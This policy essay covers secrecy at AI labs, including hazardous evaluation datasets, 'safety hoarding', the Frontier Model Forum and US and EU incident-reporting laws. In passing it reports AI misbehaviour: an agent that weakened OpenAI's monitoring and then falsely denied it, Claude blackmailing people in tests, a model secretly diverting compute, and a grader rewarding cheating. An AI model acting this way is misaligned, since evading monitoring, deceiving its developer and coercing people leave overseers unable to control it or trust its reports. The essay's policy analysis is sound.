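The case for lasting secrecy is strongest for the biological dataset. Such a dataset might contain hundreds of questions about handling a pathogen, and answers that a model should refuse to give. *We summarized the top info hazard articles*, a guide posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists, as one type of hazard, information that is harmless now but becomes dangerous through later advances. A laboratory method that only an expert can follow today might be much more dangerous once an AI model can guide a beginner through it. Publishing the dataset would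 also spoil it as a test, since developers could train future models on the answers, deliberately or by accident.

This is a good reason to control who sees the dataset but a poor reason to limit it to six companies, because a smaller developer with a capable model needs the test at least as much as Google does.

Other information stops being dangerous at a fairly predictable time. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) considers what the two governments' AI institutes should tell their counterparts abroad. Thurnherr thought that test results for an unreleased model were too sensitive to share with the whole network, but that the institutes could decide case by case after the model's release. Detailed reports of cyberattacks on leading labs were also too sensitive, because they could reveal a lab's weaknesses to thieves, though a less detailed version might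 be acceptable. Thurnherr would share definitions of an incident by default. These are one researcher's judgements, but they show how removing detail or waiting for a release can make secret information fit to share.

Companies have a weaker case for keeping accidents secret than for keeping other information secret, but a stronger motive. An accident can expose a flaw that attackers could use, and the first explanation is often wrong, so it is reasonable to delay publication by a few weeks. But companies should not keep the accident secret from whoever can fix the problem. While the flaw in Australia's Medicare portal was still open, OpenAI had reason to keep the details from the public, but also to tell the agency at once.

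### The 2025 argument over unpublished safety research

Secrecy also affects safety research. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post on the online forum LessWrong by a participant in the MATS research programme, describes "safety hoarding", in which a lab holds back useful safety work for commercial reasons. A lab might want customers to see it as the only safe choice, or to be ready before its rivals when regulation tightens. It might also hide a technique that it finds too expensive to use, since publishing it would invite people to ask why the lab had not adopted it.

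The evidence on how much research AI companies withhold came from a handful of insiders, who disagreed. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote that most of the company's safety work went unpublished. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said the company published most of its work relevant to existential risk, while Steven Adler, a former employee, remembered resistance to publishing research that drew attention to such risks. The Financial Times had reported a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers at Google DeepMind. An Anthropic researcher said staff were generally very free to publish but weighed the usefulness of a paper against the effort of writing it.

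Nobody in the discussion had measured how much safety research each lab withholds, and the researcher who wrote the post thought that lack of time and minor results probably explained most of the withholding. Better evidence comes from the driverless car industry, where Sandhaus and colleagues found in a 2025 study that the people they interviewed regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage to keep private.

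Some replies improved the argument. One reader doubted that customers would pay for protection from catastrophe, because each bears only a tiny share of the risk. If so, labs have more reason to hoard techniques that make a model reliable in everyday use than techniques that matter only in a disaster. The researcher answered that the two are hard to separate, since a model that secretly diverts computing power to its own tasks worries paying customers as well as safety specialists. Another reader pointed out that much of the labs' safety research is about supervising capable models, and that labs would be unlikely to publish it by default because it also helps make models more capable.

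Openness can also harm the lab that practises it. A reader recalled the hostile press coverage after Anthropic published tests in which its model Claude blackmailed people. Other readers disputed whether Anthropic had presented some of Claude's behaviour as a feature, but another lab could easily conclude from the episode that silence was safer.

The researcher suggested that a lab's lawyers and communications staff might let it share such findings with other labs even when they would not let it publish them. Sharing would help the labs that received the findings. It would also make publication seem less necessary, because the lab could say it had already told the people who needed to know.

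If labs shared their findings only in closed forums, outside researchers would have to guess what the labs had already done. They may repeat work, or neglect an obvious question because they assume a lab is studying it. Repetition can be useful, and Thurnherr warns that a young field may put all its effort into one approach if everybody avoids duplication. But repeating an experiment is most useful when there is a published result to compare it with, and two labs that each run it in secret cannot correct each other.

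### Claims that outsiders cannot check

When the LessWrong post urged support for the FMF, a reader asked what the organisation does, how many full-time staff it has, what its budget is, who sits on its board, and how many lab employees do FMF work as part of their job. The reader observed that some industry groups are powerful and independent while others are little more than publicity, but did not accuse the FMF of anything. The researcher conceded that the recommendation should have waited for independent evidence.

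Those answers would not help an attacker, and neither would the name of a safeguard that improved because of a warning. The FMF reports "concrete safety and security improvements" but has not named any of them.

State law is little help here. California and New York forbid AI developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and Illinois has passed the same rule. The FMF does not train models, so these rules probably do not apply to its statements. They might apply to a member that repeated those statements, but a claim of "improvements" is too vague to prove false.

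### What the law makes companies report

The public and regulators would lose less to private forums if companies had to report their serious failures anyway. Several laws now require this. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, at the same time as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315. In Europe, the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents already applies to the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out one way to comply. (The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.)

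| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | The Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
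| Can the public request the report? | No | No | No | No; EU confidentiality rules apply |
| What the public may learn | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2029; redacted audit reports | Summaries of companies' safety frameworks and model reports |

The three states also require a report within 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. All three make developers publish safety frameworks and information about each new model. In the EU, the reporting deadline is shortest for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and gets longer for serious cybersecurity breaches, deaths, and other serious harm, in that order. A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to require a report.

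The state laws cover very little of what went wrong in 2026. They use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four parts:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about, which generally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
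- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal injured nobody and probably fall outside all four. The agent that weakened OpenAI's monitoring and then falsely denied it comes closer to the fourth, but the company itself first judges whether the risk of catastrophe has risen. If OpenAI filed a report in California, the public could not see it.

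The European rules are much broader. If they apply to a breach in Australia, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare case to the AI Office in Brussels within five days of learning of its model's role. The company had recorded the breach by 12 August, so the report would have been due by 17 August, 24 days before it emailed the Australian agency. But none of the four reporting schemes requires a developer to warn the victim.

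Politicians sometimes describe these laws as more open than they are. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the RAISE Act "expands access to critical safety incident reports". That is true for officials, because the new office may pass reports to other government bodies, but the public has no right to see them. The office could partly change this, since the Act lets it consider new publication requirements, including for information gathered after an incident.

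### Could a private forum stand in for the law?

The three states would let a developer follow a federal standard on incident reporting instead of their own. According to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, Illinois is the strictest because it also requires the federal standard to match its rules on risk assessment and independent audits. A federal statute or "guidance document" can qualify, but a standard written by a private forum cannot. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to follow it breaks state law.

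The forums can also influence the law indirectly. Each state asks large developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their safety frameworks. Most of the leading American developers belong to the FMF, so the practices they settle on in private are likely to become the consensus. Relying on industry consensus saves legislators from writing technical rules that would soon be out of date, but it also lets companies help decide how much the law requires of them, in meetings where no regulator or critic can object.

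### Should telling a forum create a duty to report?

The Frontier Model Forum warns that taking part in a forum should not trigger a duty to report. It also objects to short deadlines based on the assumption that a company has already found the root cause.

The laws largely deal with the objection about deadlines. The states ask for the date, the reason the event qualifies and a short plain description, and they let the company amend its report later. The EU's Code doesn't ask for the root cause until later reports, and the final one is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident.

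The worry about forums has more substance, although it applies more to the company receiving a warning than to the one sending it. In all three states, a developer's duty arises from an incident involving its own models, whether or not it tells a forum. But if Microsoft warns Google about a failure, and Google's engineers then suspect the same failure in a Google model, the warning could help start New York's 72 hours, which begin when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer that Google not receive such warnings.

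The EU's Code goes further by requiring companies that sign it to update a model's risk report, and send the new version to the AI Office, if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. One of the Code's examples of such a reason is a near miss involving "a similar model", which might include a competitor's. A private warning about a rival's near miss could therefore oblige the recipient to send the regulator an updated report. This is inconvenient for the company, but a warning is meant to make the recipient reconsider whether its own model is safe.

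The argument against secrecy is that companies could disclose bad news to the forum instead of the public. A company could describe an accident as a near miss, tell five competitors about it, and then claim to have handled it responsibly. It could do this legally because the states' reporting thresholds are so high. The FMF wants narrow definitions for mandatory reports and voluntary channels for everything else. If legislators agreed, officials might hear very little until somebody was hurt.

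A reasonable rule would be that telling a forum about an event neither creates a duty to report it nor satisfies one. Regulators could also promise not to treat a shared warning as a confession. Reports to the AI Office are similarly "not an admission of wrongdoing" under the recitals of the EU's Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to the data breach notification rules and leaves open whether regulators will honour it in practice.

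### Ways to reveal part of what a forum knows

Legislators have chosen anonymised digests as the remedy. California's emergency office must produce yearly summaries from 1 January 2027. These may be nearly empty because so few events meet the definition of a reportable incident, and if there has been only one, readers will probably guess whose it was. A forum's digest would work better if it described causes instead of events. For example, "an automated grader rewarded cheating" is useful to any lab and could have come from any of them.

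Delayed publication would do more for outside researchers. The sender of each warning could choose a publication date based on the type of information, and the forum would publish it then unless the sender gave a reason for an extension. For an accident, 90 days would usually be enough. Members might share less if they knew their warnings would eventually become public, and a forum could test this by starting with jailbreaks that everyone has already fixed. Legislators could instead force labs to publish safety research, but the LessWrong researcher fears that labs would relabel it as ordinary product research or do less of it.

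Publishing counts of the warnings members exchange takes little effort and creates almost no information hazard. A breakdown by type would be much more informative than a total. If it showed 60 warnings about jailbreaks and none about accidents in a year when OpenAI's public page listed 19 cases of misbehaviour, readers would know that the forum was not passing on accidents.

Outside auditors could check claims without revealing secrets. From 2028 the Illinois General Assembly requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and some of the conditions would suit a forum:

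- The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in one another, and the fee may not depend on the result.
- The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer may insist that the auditor reads them on its premises and takes no copies.
- The developer publishes a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

An auditor with the same access to the FMF's channel could tell the public whether warnings had led to the improvements the FMF describes, and could check whether any warning described an event the sender should have reported to a government. The Illinois audits will do neither, because they cover the law's section on safety frameworks but not its section on reporting incidents, and they examine each developer separately. New York's final law has no audit requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After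 Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Auditors also depend on the companies for their fees and, like any outside host, would have trouble finding qualified staff.

A smaller developer needs the information itself to learn how to test its own model, and a satisfactory audit would not provide it. The LessWrong researcher suggests confidentiality agreements, like those between universities and companies, to let academics work with material too dangerous to publish. For the most dangerous datasets, a forum could keep the questions private, run the test on the outside developer's model, and send back only the score.
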